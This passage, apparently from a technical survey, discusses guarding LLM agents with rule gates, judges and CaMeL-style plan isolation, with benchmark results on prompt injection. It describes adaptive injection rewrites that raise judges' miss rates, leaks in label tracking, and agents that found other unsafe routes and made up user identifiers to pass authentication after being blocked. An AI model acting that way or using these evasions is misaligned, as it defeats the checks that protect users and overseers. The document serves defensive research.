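Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent does not address attacks through the agent's text and that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand.

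Progent is less suited to the airline's problem, where the user's own request may be forbidden. Rules derived from Taylor's request would permit the cancellation unless the developer adds a permanent rule against it. This may explain why Progent did not reduce violations when Sankar and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench. With Progent, 2.6% of runs included a forbidden change, compared with 2.0% without any guard, and task success fell from 72.7% to 66.9%. The comparison used LeanGuard's rules as the standard, which favours LeanGuard.

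*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes AgentSpec as a language for rules made of triggers, conditions and enforcement mechanisms. For example, a cancellation request could trigger a rule that refuses the request if the fare is basic economy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a competing system, claims that languages of this type cannot refer to the data behind the tools. If so, the rule could not check the fare.

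Cedar, from Amazon, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, are general access-control languages that companies already use for ordinary software. Both can express the airline's fare rule if the harness supplies the booking data with each request. Neither keeps a history, so for a rule about earlier events the harness also has to record those events and supply them. He and Yu point out that such engines accept the caller's identity and the context of the request as given, but an agent may have misunderstood the situation, so the booking data should come from the database.

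Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, can require one call to come before another and compare the two. For instance, the shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens an order, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C can also require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it. No check can force the model to make that call, so Agent-C tests whether the run can still end in compliance and marks the run as an error if the agent stops before making it.

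With open-weight models, Agent-C checks tool calls during constrained decoding. If the solver finds that a call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With commercial models, it sends a new request. Tasks run on Qwen3-32B took 44% longer with Agent-C than without any guard.

On the original τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the airline's rules in 70% of runs without a guard and in 100% with Agent-C, which again guarantees this by design. In 17 shop scenarios with a malicious customer, the model completed the harmful request in 29% without a guard and in none with one. With AgentSpec, using rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it, Qwen3-32B followed all the airline's rules in 79% of runs. However, it completed slightly more tasks within the rules with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

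The three studies of customer-service rules allow a rough comparison of how enforcement affects task success:

| Study and model | Airline: without → with | Shop: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% → 42.0% | |
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 71.6% | |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% → 43.5% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, GPT-5 | 38.0% → 42.8% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
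| Sankar and colleagues, five Qwen models | 68.8% → 71.2% | 73.9% → 66.0% |

Absolute scores can't be compared between studies because they used different versions of the tasks. Kamath and colleagues also counted any run that broke a rule as a failure, so some of their gain comes from the measure itself. But all five airline results show an improvement. When the tools allow changes that the rules forbid, such a change usually makes the task fail, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. The shop results are mixed, and an extra layer of rules may do more harm than good there.

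### Who writes the rules

The airline's policy is written in English, and someone has to turn it into code. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the rules and then corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines for the three companies. Kamath and colleagues left the job entirely to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the shop's rules from the policy text. An agent with a small Qwen model got exactly the same results with these rules as with the hand-written ones. But the generated rules included some unnecessary checks, and one test on familiar tasks cannot show that the two versions agree in every case.

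Sankar and colleagues translated only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model judged 1,349 finished runs that used LeanGuard with feedback against the full policy, and still flagged 88. Some of these involved rules that the translation had left out, such as not transferring a customer to a person too early, or collecting all the items for an exchange before making it. In other cases the judge was wrong, as when it objected to 18 activations of phone roaming although the system's data showed that the customers' lines were abroad.

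Other rules depend on facts that are not in any database. Suppose Taylor had bought insurance. The airline would then allow the cancellation if the insurance covered her reason, so a gate would have to determine whether a "family emergency" counts. If it used the reason the agent enters, the check would again depend on the model. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can check using the current data and the call. When a rule needs interpretation, the gate can refer the case to a person.

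Customer confirmation is a particularly common example, because a rule in code can only check for a record that the customer agreed. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval. If the agent calls this tool without asking the customer, the rule is still satisfied and the run counts as fully compliant. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, a separate language model decided whether the customer had confirmed. It was sometimes wrong, and in one case it dropped a payment limit the customer had set. Of the 182 calls that LeanGuard approved but the judge flagged, 71 concerned a confirmation that LeanGuard had on record.

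These choices also affect how serious the problem appears. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of the airline runs, while Sankar and colleagues found forbidden changes in only 2% of runs with much smaller models. The 30% figure includes steps such as looking up another customer's booking. The 2% figure covers only calls that changed data, and the researchers could not check confirmations after the fact.

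A company can avoid having the gate interpret the conversation by asking the customer for confirmation outside it. In the design by Sankar and colleagues, the customer sees the exact change on a trusted screen and approves it there. The approval is valid once, for that change only, and expires if the booking changes in the meantime. The agent cannot produce the approval itself.

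## Which rules can be enforced and what an imperfect judge costs

Some rules need a judge because no database holds the answer, as with Taylor's "family emergency". Others are beyond any gate, however good its information. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out where these limits lie and how many permitted actions an imperfect judge has to block. The work is a preprint by a single researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Its main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user, under three rules:

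- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap.
- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

### Safety properties

All three rules are what computer scientists call safety properties. A run is a sequence of actions, and a prefix is the beginning of a run. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite prefix after which no further actions can make the run permitted. For example, if the daily cap is $1,000 and the assistant sends the same person $800 and then $300 in one day, it has broken the rule whatever it does next.

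A check can never detect a violation of the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", because a missing confirmation may still come, even a thousand actions after the assistant has paid.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about what the program will do later. In one of the paper's examples, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops any message in the second state. In another example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

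### Why a gate cannot enforce more

A proof needs an exact definition of enforcement. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets two requirements. Soundness means that whatever gets through obeys the rule, and transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

Ray applies a strict version of both to a gate that decides on each action before it runs and cannot take it back afterwards. Permitted runs must pass through completely unchanged. Such a gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, and the proof is short:

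1. Suppose a gate could enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run in which every prefix could still continue into a permitted run.
2. Let the agent propose the actions of this forbidden run one at a time.
3. At each step, the history looks exactly like the beginning of some permitted run. Blocking the next action would interfere with that permitted run, so transparency requires the gate to allow it.
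4. The gate therefore allows every action, and the whole forbidden run takes place. This contradicts soundness.

In the payment example, the gate has to allow the payment because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the money has already gone.

The gate can enforce a safety property by refusing any action that would complete a violation, because no permitted run contains such an action. It only needs to be able to detect that action from the history and the facts it has. Letting the gate rewrite actions as well as block them does not let it enforce any more rules.

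### Holding an action back

Some monitors can also delay an action. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton could hold the payment back, let the program continue as if it had paid, and release the payment when the confirmation arrives. Databases use the same idea when they save a group of changes only once the group is complete.

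This lets the monitor enforce every safety property and some other rules, but not all rules. For example, it cannot in general enforce the rule that every opened file is eventually closed. If a program always opens a new file before closing the previous one, at least one file is always open, so the monitor can never safely release what it has held back.

Delay also works only if the program can continue without the real result. Ligatti and colleagues use email as a counterexample, since a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. Agents are usually in this position, because the model needs the result of one tool call to choose the next. According to their 2003 report, if a program can attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor has to let each permitted action through before it sees the next, the monitor can enforce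 only safety properties, even if it can suppress or insert actions.

This is why Agent-C, which accepts rules that require a later call, can only mark a run as an error if the agent stops before making that call. A developer can often find a safety property that gives most of the same protection. For instance, a gate could refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which leaves at most one unconfirmed payment at a time.

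A gate cannot enforce a deadline such as "a confirmation must arrive within ten minutes," because time keeps passing after the gate stops the agent. The deadline is still a safety property, because a violation is certain once the ten minutes are up. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. If the limit is counted in program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

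### Counters, flags and judges

The assistant's three rules are all safety properties, but they need different information.

| Rule | What the gate keeps | When it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | A running total for each recipient and day | The total plus the new transfer exceeds the cap |
| Revocation | One flag, which revocation switches on | The agent tries to send anything while the flag is on |
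| Personal data | The list of approved recipients | The recipient is not on the list and a judge finds personal data in the email |

Ordinary code applies the cap and the revocation rule correctly every time, provided its inputs are right. The cap needs a clock that the agent can't change. The revocation rule is exact if the user presses a button, but if the user writes "please stop now" in the chat, something has to interpret the message. Schneider also warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending holds only if its definition of "send" includes them all.

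LeanGuard's rules about past events likewise rely on stored records. The personal-data rule is harder to enforce because no counter or flag can establish whether text contains personal data. A developer could avoid using the judge by blocking every email to unapproved recipients, which would enforce the original rule but also stop harmless emails.

Simple counters also let a program check the rules themselves for mistakes. A developer might want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that never does is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can test whether a counter is zero. Such rules can simulate any computer program, so answering the question for all of them would require determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

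The question has an answer for caps and revocations. The totals only go up, so the checking program can treat all values above the cap as the same. Each recipient has a separate total, so the program only needs to examine one recipient. The check could still take a long time in the worst case.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

A judge that scores each action, as PromptGuard 2 scores text, makes fewer misses but more false blocks when the developer lowers the threshold. Suppose a judge sorts 100 forbidden and 100 permitted emails into three groups (the numbers are invented):

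| Judge's score | Forbidden emails | Permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 10 |
| Medium | 25 | 30 |
| Low | 5 | 60 |

If the gate blocks only high scores, it misses 30% of the forbidden emails and stops 10% of the permitted ones. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% and stops 40%. If it blocks a random half of the medium group instead, it misses 17.5% and stops 25%. It has to block every email to catch all the forbidden ones.

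These combinations form a frontier, the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the gate should first block the scores that are most common among forbidden items relative to permitted ones. In the example, high scores are seven times as common among forbidden emails as among permitted ones, while medium scores are slightly less common among forbidden emails. No method that uses only these scores can miss just 5% of the forbidden emails while stopping fewer than 40% of the permitted ones.

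Giving a judge more information can improve the frontier and never worsens it if the judge uses the information perfectly, but a real judge may use it badly. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The call and the instruction behind it were identical within each pair, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. Every judge received this information about the source. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest. One with half a billion gave equal scores in every pair, so it made no use of the source information.

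### Errors over many steps

An agent may take many actions in one run, and a single miss can be enough to cause harm. Let β be the judge's miss rate and H the number of steps, and suppose that the agent attempts a violation at every step. The judge catches one violation with probability 1 − β and all of them with probability (1 − β)^H. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − (1 − β)^H

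With β = 0.05 and H = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A judge that catches 95% of violations would more likely than not miss at least one. To keep the risk for the whole run at 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.26%.

This case is pessimistic because most agents do not attempt a violation at every step. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being an attempted violation, the risk over 20 steps falls to about 9.5%.

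The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are independent across steps. This is often doubtful, since a judge that misses one disguised email will probably miss the next one like it. If the judge always either missed all 20 violations in a run or caught all 20, the risk for the run would be only 5%. If no run contained more than one miss, the risk would be 100%. The miss rate alone therefore does not determine the real risk, and the 64% figure depends on assuming independence.

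### Adding a second judge

Developers can run several judges and block an action if any of them flags it. A violation then gets through only if every judge misses it. But each added judge may also block permitted actions by mistake.

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 10% of permitted actions, and an action is blocked if either judge blocks it. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1% of violations and wrongly block 19% of permitted actions. If they make exactly the same errors, both rates stay at 10%. If they never miss the same violation, the combined miss rate is zero, while the false-block rate can be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how often they wrongly block the same actions.

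The combined miss rate is never higher than the better judge's, but the individual error rates do not guarantee that it will be lower, so the judges have to be tested together. A second judge helps most if it catches what the first one misses, perhaps because it receives different data.

Ray found that averaging the scores of several judges raised AUC slightly, from 0.814 for the best single judge in this comparison to 0.828 for an average of two and 0.839 for an average of three. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. Ray did not test whether these gains could be due to chance.

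Judges can also share a weakness. On 34 attacker goals that the judges normally flagged, Ray tried 12 misleading rewrites of the text and counted the most effective one for each goal. The miss rate rose by 45 percentage points for one judge and 64 for another. Even when either judge could block, it rose by 41 points. Ray chose the goals and rewrites in a way that favours the attacker, so these figures don't show how often combined judges fail in general.

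### Tests with 23 judges

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 short instructions from a later version of AgentDojo, counting the 97 user tasks as permitted and the 35 attacker goals as violations. The judges that produced a score rated how likely each action was to break a policy, from 0 to 100. Their AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. With so few items, the test could usually detect only AUC differences of about 0.1 or more, so it provides little evidence about which judge is best.

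The test was also unusually hard in one respect, because the judges received only the instruction, without the conversation or any tool results. An attacker's request to transfer money can look just like a user's, so some of the errors probably come from this missing context.

Ray then calibrated the judges, which means setting the threshold from examples with known answers:

1. The judge scores n known violations, and the developer chooses a target miss rate δ.
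2. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down.
3. The gate blocks everything with that score or higher. If the position is zero, it blocks everything.

If future violations resemble the examples, the average miss rate will be at most δ. For a run of H steps, the developer can use δ/H instead, which keeps the risk for the whole run below δ even if the judge's errors are not independent.

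Ray repeatedly split the items in half, which left about 17 violations for calibration. With a target of 5%, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero, so every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, the position rounds down to one, so the threshold is the lowest score of any known violation. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, then missed 1% of the violations but wrongly blocked 78% of the permitted items (95% interval 66–90%). A single violation that the judge scores low is enough to lower the threshold this far.

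More examples would help. By the same formula, a developer who wants a 5% limit over 20 steps needs at least 399 known violations to avoid blocking everything. Ray also describes a method that calibrates on whole runs and needs fewer. It also helps if the judge can separate violations from permitted calls more clearly. On a set of 60 tool calls with clearer violations, a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% target wrongly blocked only 3% of the permitted calls. The 78% figure therefore reflects one judge on one difficult test with few examples.

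Calibration also does little to protect against an attacker, because the attacker's violations will not resemble the examples. Ray added a short misleading text to what the judge saw, without changing the underlying item. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. This was only one rewrite, and an attacker who tried several could do better. Such an attack would not affect the cap or the revocation rule, because their checks don't use the text.

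### How a block changes what the agent does next

The 132 instructions tested judges without an agent. Ray also put a gate inside AgentDojo and ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, an old and fairly small model, on 949 attacked cases per setting. The gate scored every proposed tool call and dropped those that scored at or above the threshold.

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Attack success | Task success |
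|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks, but only by blocking 78% of all calls. That share includes calls whether or not they were permitted, so it is not comparable with Gemma's false-block rate, which is also 78%. In the office workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance. The two judges used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that smaller judges are safer.

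Gemma-2-9B scored well on the 132 instructions, with an AUC of 0.813, but none of the three thresholds Ray tried in the bank and Slack settings significantly reduced successful attacks. In the bank setting, it blocked up to 35% of calls. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, and task success fell from 41% to 33%.

One reason is that a block changes what the agent does next. Without the result it expected, the agent may give up, try a different tool or attempt the same thing another way. Ray ran 389 cases with and without the gate and compared them one by one. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the gate seems to have led to almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

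Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's later actions, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in these settings the first time and 38 the second. Running the agent twice without a gate and comparing the cases would show how much of the difference is noise. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) independently supports Ray's interpretation. It reports that agents on τ-bench found other unsafe routes after a check blocked a direct violation, and that they made up user identifiers to get past authentication.

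A test that only scores recorded actions, like Meta's test of LlamaFirewall, can't show how an agent will respond to being blocked. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that behave identically until they are blocked. After a block, one attempts no more violations, while the other may attempt a new one. Without blocking, their records and the judge's scores are the same, but the second agent needs a stricter gate. Developers therefore have to run the agent with the gate in place to find out how well the gate works.

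A gate can also block fewer permitted proposals at the same level of risk if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a small model with invented probabilities, Ray lets the agent try again once after a block. The second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal scored high and 2% of the time if the first scored low. A gate with a record can block the second proposal after a high first score and allow it after a low one. To keep the risk of a violation at 5%, it has to block an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, while a gate that applies one fixed rule to the current score has to block 1.14. To use this on a real agent, a developer would first have to measure how that agent responds to being blocked.

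## How CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the plan

The gates and judges described so far check tool calls from a model that has already read everything, including any injected text. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a model instead writes the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented the system in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

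### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model decides what to do and a second one reads the untrusted text. It has three parts:

- The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that calls the tools. It never sees what they return.
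- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary code. It runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results as variables.

This separation stops an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, but not from supplying false data for them. The interpreter therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "Readers" record who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels.

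### Sending Bob his document

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the document Bob asked for to the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program, with invented tool names:

```python
notes = get_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob asked for", notes, str)
document = get_file(title)
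send_email(to=address, text="Here is the document.", attachment=document)
```

Without an attack, it runs as follows:

1. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted, because other people can write in them.
2. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns Bob's address and the title. The interpreter records that both came from the notes.
3. The interpreter fetches the document. Its readers are the people the user has shared it with, and suppose that Bob is one of them.
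4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs the policy for sending emails. A simple policy could require that the recipient is one of the document's readers. Bob is, so the interpreter sends the email.

Now suppose an attacker can write in the notes.

| What the attacker adds | What happens |
|---|---|
| An order to delete the user's files | The quarantined model may read it as an instruction, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that deletes anything |
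| A false email address for Bob | The quarantined model may return the attacker's address, but the policy denies the call because the attacker is not one of the document's readers |
| The title of a different document that Bob may read | The policy allows the call, and Bob receives the wrong document |

Whether the second attack succeeds depends on the policy. If the document were public, the simple policy would let the email go to the attacker. A stricter policy could require the recipient's address to come from the user's own request. This would always stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate email, because the user said the address was in the notes.

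### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow paths in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions, so untrusted text cannot add a step to that program.

Untrusted text can still influence which of the plan's existing steps run. If the program sends the document today when it is marked urgent in the notes and schedules it for Monday otherwise, whoever writes the notes chooses when it is sent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a violation.

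The guarantee offers little protection when the task is to follow a document's instructions. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions exactly. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on this task without its policies. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool and used the file's contents to select which branches to run. The attacker's text could therefore trigger almost any action without changing the program, and both attacks succeeded.

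A similar problem arises when a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file and an attacker has replaced the file. The agent makes a payment, as the user wanted, but with false details. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper reports such a case as one of its two successful attacks and places it outside the system's threat model.

CaMeL also trusts the user. If Sophia Taylor asks the airline's agent to cancel her ticket, her request goes directly to the privileged model, which makes the cancellation part of the plan. A policy would still have to look up her fare to check whether the cancellation is allowed.

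### Gaps in the label tracking

The policies work only if the labels are right. Garby and colleagues found several cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to track a value's origin. In one, the interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted after it is inserted into fixed text.

Information can also leak through steps that the program skips. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret. But anyone who learns that the variable is still "yes" knows that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. It affects any tracker that follows only the steps a program takes.

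The third gap lies outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL has the privileged model write a new one, and this retry loop does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of secret information, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and the agent's whole loop runs inside the tracked program. They proved in the proof language Lean that secret inputs cannot affect the public results of any LLMbda program, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers agents that write and run their own code. It assumes that developers label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The experiments used simulated tools written in LLMbda.

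### Results on AgentDojo

In the published results that Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote, CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of tasks without an attack and 54.5% under attack, and no attacks succeeded. The undefended GPT-4o agent that they tested themselves completed 83.0% of tasks without an attack, so CaMeL prevented the attacks but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. These figures come from separate experiments because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the CaMeL results.

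Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched on and off.

| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

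The policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped very few additional attacks. With only 16 different tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way, and some attacked runs did not finish. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, however, the attacker needs a tool call that no reasonable program for the user's task would contain. Fixing the plan in advance generally defeats these attacks without any policy, which plausibly explains why adding the policies stopped so few more.

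The policies still have a use, because in the other 47 combinations the plan already contains the steps an attacker needs. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on those combinations, but the benchmark's attacks were not written to target them.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against adaptive attacks. A language model rewrites an injection over six rounds. It is told only how often each version worked, not which defence is in use. The tests used 57 tasks and 389 attacked cases from AgentDojo. The table shows eight of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to attack.

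| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Language model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits permissions to the user's task | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
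| DRIFT | Compares calls with a planned course of action | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted data | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks each value | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Rewriting the attacks helped the attacker most against the filters. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but over a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. A filter has to recognise malicious text, and an attacker can write a false payment notice that contains nothing resembling an instruction. CaMeL and ROPE check where a value came from, so rewording the attack makes little difference.

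Across the five models in the main tests, 0.0% to 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and all the successes were in the travel setting. One of the attacker's goals there only requires the agent to repeat a sentence in its answer, which may explain most of them. When there was no attack, agents using CaMeL completed 26.3% to 52.6% of tasks, compared with 63.2% to 89.5% for undefended agents. Some of CaMeL's protection may therefore come from agents that did nothing. Agents using ROPE completed more of the tasks in the table, but some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed ROPE.

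Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some requests state the action and all its details, such as a change to a specific new address. Others state the action but leave a detail to a document, as in "pay this bill". A few leave the action itself open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases of the first type, 63.9% of the second and 87.5% of the third, though the last figure rests on only 24 cases. The open requests are also the hardest for CaMeL, because the privileged model has to write a program for actions that the request doesn't specify.

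### Why ordinary tasks fail

Before a tool has returned anything, the privileged model has to write the code that will process its result. An ordinary agent can read a list of appointments and infer its format, but CaMeL's privileged model must be given the format in advance, for example that each appointment has a field called "start" with a date in it. Many tool descriptions give a schema for the arguments but not for the result, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the missing formats to all the tools in their tests. This work has to be done once for each tool.

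Someone also has to write the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's four settings and 46 functions that need rules for labeling their results. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, because it would have required extensive new policies. They cite an earlier AgentDyn test in which CaMeL completed no tasks with any model.

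Even with good formats and policies, the main difficulty is that the agent cannot revise its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the program had no such step. In other cases, a tool could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, which the program used as if the dates matched.

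CaMeL seems to reduce performance less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These agents ran without any policies, so the loss comes from the fixed plan, not from blocked calls.

Small models often cannot write a working program. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Depending on the model, the final program failed to execute in up to 68% of runs, even after as many as ten rounds of repairs. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. It also used 93,700 tokens per run, while undefended agents used 28,000. But only 20 of 13,935 attacks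 succeeded, 17 of them on a single model.

### Letting selected values through

Many of the blocked tasks are legitimate, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. To permit them, a developer needs a way to let an untrusted value reach a sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues gave LLMbda an "endorse" command, which marks a particular value as trusted. Their agent, Randori, writes its endorsements into the plan before it reads any outside data. An injection therefore cannot add one, and a reviewer can find them all in the code.

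With endorsement, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks on GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. On the two models tested both ways, removing the endorsement command lowered the number from 36 to 30 on one and from 31 to 26 on the other. Of 1,296 attacks on Randori with endorsement, two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the system blocked this attack. But the privileged model decides what to endorse, and the language does not prevent it from endorsing too much.

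FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in 2025, also combines two models with labels on data. According to Garby and colleagues, its security proof covers one fixed agent loop, while CaMeL can run any program that its privileged model writes but has no comparable proof. FIDES does not track secrets that influence which steps a program takes. It can also let an untrusted value through if it comes from a small set of options. If a quarantined model sorts an email into one of eight categories, for example, an attacker can influence which category it picks but cannot insert text. The choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which limits how much an attacker can communicate but not how much damage a wrong choice can do. A choice between approving and refusing a refund carries at most one bit, but an attacker who influences it could still get the refund approved.

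### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, while the program is running. But the program exists before the first call, so a developer can check it as a whole. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this in three steps:

1. It translates the program into a finite set of states and records at each point which tool the program calls and whether the arguments come from untrusted data.
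2. A model checker, which is a program that examines every possible path through such a set of states, tests whether any path breaks a rule.
3. If one does, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which then tries to repair the program.

The rules can refer to the future. One of them, for an agent that handles security alerts at a company, reads:

AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

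AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "on every path, sooner or later", so the rule requires that the agent eventually resolve each ticket it opens or pass it to the response team. Schneider proved that a gate that has only a record of past actions cannot enforce such a rule. CaMeLoT can check it because the plan includes the intended next steps. It cannot guarantee that the plan will succeed, so if a tool fails or a policy stops the program halfway, the ticket stays open.

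Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for this agent, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them, so the result shows what CaMeLoT can do but not how often that would matter in practice.

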